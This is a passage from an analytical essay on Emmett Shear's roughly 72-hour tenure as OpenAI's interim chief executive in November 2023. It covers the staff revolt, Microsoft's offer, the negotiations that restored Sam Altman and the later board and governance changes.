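Shear did nothing as chief executive to slow AI down. None of the three items in his 30-day plan concerned the pace of research, and one was to turn the management team into "an effective force to drive results for our customers". Henshall observed at the time that Shear seemed to be taking a "business-led approach", despite his talk of existential risk. Before he took the job, Shear had been consulting for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which someone who wanted the whole industry stopped would be unlikely to do. He declared himself "deeply pleased" when Altman, the accelerationists' candidate, got the job back (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*).

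This is weak evidence about what Shear would have done with more time. He had about three days, and most of his staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, where they would have gone on building the same technology. A chief executive in that position would have talked about customers regardless of his views on AGI. The December interview suggests that he wouldn't have tried to slow research in the near term, but he gave it after he had left, so it didn't commit him to anything.

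Slowing AI development has since become an acceptable position at OpenAI. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He and Altman have also proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", The Decoder reported.

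## How Shear's tenure ended

Microsoft had already given OpenAI's staff another place to work before Shear posted his first statement as chief executive. His views on the pace of AI had little to do with how short his tenure was.

### Microsoft's offer

Late on Sunday 19 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Nadella had also hired the three senior researchers who resigned on Friday. He said other colleagues were welcome to follow, and by Monday OpenAI's employees were saying Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

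This made a mass resignation believable. People who threaten to quit over their boss's firing normally risk their salaries, and they may find that nobody else meant it. OpenAI's employees could expect to do much the same work for the same boss if they left, and each had less to lose by leaving as more colleagues signed up to go.

Nadella's offer to hire OpenAI's entire workforce may have been partly a bargaining move. Fortune (2023) reported that investors including Nadella had spent the weekend trying to get OpenAI to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman kept negotiating his return after Microsoft announced his new job. Microsoft never had to carry out the offer, but investors liked the idea, and its shares rose on Monday to close at a record high. Nadella said he was still committed to the partnership with OpenAI.

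### The staff letter

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all four directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They wrote that they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence", as quoted in CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*.

Published counts of the signatures range from 500 to more than 750, mainly because people kept signing until Tuesday. CBS News reported that more than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed on Monday. Gordon gives 700 for the same day, and IBTimes UK's *Staff Protest Leads to Sam Altman Return as OpenAI CEO* gives over 730, or about 95%. By Tuesday evening all but 20 employees had signed, according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets. That is about 750 people, close to Field's final figure.

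The number of signatures probably overstates how many people were devoted to Altman, because refusing to sign takes some courage once nearly all of one's colleagues have signed. But the directors had to worry about how many people would leave, and those who signed under pressure might well have left under pressure too.

Shear's appointment was one of the staff's complaints. In their letter, they accused the directors of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company", and Murati's signature came first. She, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, led the staff's campaign, according to the Financial Times. Altman knew about a letter before the board received one. In texts that night, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". The revolt was therefore better organised than it looked from outside, although three executives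 could hardly have made 750 people sign.

Sutskever also signed the petition, even though he had voted to fire Altman and had announced Shear's appointment to the staff. On Monday he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Field reports that early that morning Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She thought so, because "Ilya signed our petition".

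With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority. The employees had no power to remove them, but analysts at New Street Research expected the directors would have to resign or "be left by themselves".

Shear had no chance to win the staff over. When Sutskever invited them on the company's messaging system to a meeting with their new boss, they answered with a stream of middle-finger emojis, two people told the Financial Times. Most of those in the building left. The gesture was probably meant more for the board than for Shear, since Sutskever was one of the directors who had fired Altman and few of the staff can have known Shear. He still had to run the company without them. Daniel Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote that people would forever see Shear's hiring as a "tainted move".

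By Monday, Shear was likely to lose the job whatever the directors did. Altman would replace him if they gave in, and if they held out and the employees carried out their signed threat to quit, he would be in charge of about twenty people. His only hope was to persuade the staff to stay, and for that he needed an explanation of the firing, which he didn't have. A person with direct knowledge of the directors' position told the Financial Times that the directors were under legal constraints during the talks, which may be why Shear couldn't get their reasons in writing.

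### The settlement

By Tuesday the talks were in their fifth day and had narrowed to a small group. Altman had the support of his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, and other OpenAI executives took part. According to Bloomberg, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner negotiated together for the board, and Shear also represented them.

Several people with direct knowledge of the discussions told the Financial Times that the staff revolt was the main reason the directors gave in. Some investors were also exploring a lawsuit, though it was unclear how they could sue directors whose duty was to humanity, not to investors. An employee of one venture firm said this threat "helped them come to the table". The directors had already been talking to Altman over the weekend, so at most the threat made them more willing to settle.

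The hardest question was who would sit on the new board. The outgoing directors wanted to keep Altman off it. His supporters wanted members whom investors would take seriously but who would look independent. The two sides had trouble agreeing on a third member and considered a long list of candidates before settling on Larry Summers.

Texts from 21 November between Altman and three Microsoft executives, disclosed at the 2026 trial, show part of that search. GeekWire reports that they discussed more than a dozen possible directors. Scott called Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman was proposing a board of Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president,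 thought Summers "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others would too. Nadella asked for permission to call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers used these texts to argue that Microsoft had too much influence over a nonprofit in which it had no formal say. Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The texts do show Microsoft's executives vetting the people who would oversee their business partner. But Altman seems, from his reply, to have accepted terms he disliked, which suggests the old directors still had some bargaining power on the last day.

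Soon after 10pm on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with Taylor chairing a "new initial board" alongside Summers and D'Angelo. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. Toner wrote on leaving that the directors had not been "motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Fortune (2023).

In return, the directors got an independent investigation and an assurance that Altman would not rejoin the board. One of the four directors who had fired him also stayed, although the staff had demanded that all four resign. The staff was about to quit, but the directors could still get substantial concessions because Altman's side also wanted OpenAI to survive, and only the board could hand it over intact.

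### "Part of the solution"

Shear posted that night that he was "deeply pleased by this result, after ~72 very intense hours of work". He said he hadn't been sure what the right path would be when he joined OpenAI, but that this path had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", and that he was glad to have been "a part of the solution".

The length of Shear's tenure is open to argument. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* put it at 55 hours and 32 minutes. About 49 hours passed between the first press report of his appointment and the announcement of the deal. Shear may have been counting from when he started work on the problem.

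His actions during that time are less clear. One person told the Financial Times that he "played a key role in the talks", but the newspaper didn't specify the role or which side the person was on. Gizmodo asked what Shear had done to deserve any credit, and wrote that his worries about AI had made no difference to OpenAI's direction. That may be true, but he could have helped broker the deal without getting the policies he wanted.

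On Monday Shear had promised an independent investigation, and on Tuesday the directors secured one in the deal. Shear may have proposed it during the negotiations, or at least made it easier for Altman's side to accept, since he had publicly announced it as a neutral step. However, the directors had their own reason to want an investigation, because they believed the facts would support them.

Shear reportedly told people that he wouldn't stay without an explanation, and that threat may have mattered more than anything he said in the talks. At least two people had refused the job before he took it. If he quit, the directors would have needed a fourth chief executive within a week, for a company whose staff were leaving, so the threat gave them another reason not to hold out. This assumes that Bloomberg's unnamed sources were right about the threat.

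The trial evidence adds little. Shear takes no part in the texts about the new board, as GeekWire describes them, but those were between Altman and Microsoft, who were unlikely to include the board's representative. Altman showed no sign of a grudge against Shear, and replied to one of his posts the next day with "lol love you Emmett". Shear probably helped bring about a settlement that the staff had already made very likely, but there is no good evidence that he designed it.

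His claim about safety is easier to defend if he was comparing the deal with the alternatives. If the talks had failed, Altman and most of the researchers would have continued their work inside Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority. Altman might have returned with a board of his choosing and no investigation if the directors had given in. For someone with Shear's fears about AI, the compromise was better than either outcome, though how much better depended on what the new board did next.

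### What became of the 30-day plan

Two parts of Shear's plan ended when he left the job. Altman's return settled the question of the management team, and Shear no longer had a reason to report what employees and customers had told him. The new board took over the investigation and the question of governance.

Shear had wanted a full report within 30 days, but WilmerHale's review ended in March 2024 without a written one. In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and longtime critic of Altman, summarizes a New Yorker investigation of the affair. By his account, WilmerHale looked only at narrow claims of possible criminality, when it should have examined Altman's earlier conduct more broadly. Altman told the magazine he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright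 lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might make another necessary.

Shear had said he would push for significant governance changes if the investigation called for them. The biggest change came before any investigation began, when three of the four remaining directors agreed to leave. Taylor then promised a "qualified and diverse board" and better governance procedures. In March 2024 OpenAI announced three more directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the texts of 21 November.

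Altman rejoined the board at the same time, less than four months after the old directors got the assurance that he wouldn't. The published accounts don't say how long the assurance was supposed to last. Summers resigned in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein. By then OpenAI had restructured its business, leaving the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

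Shear later founded Softmax, a company that studies AI alignment by simulating groups of interacting agents. In *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (Krier and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast from Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, he rejects the usual aim of controlling AI and explains that he wants to teach it to care about people, an approach he calls "organic alignment".
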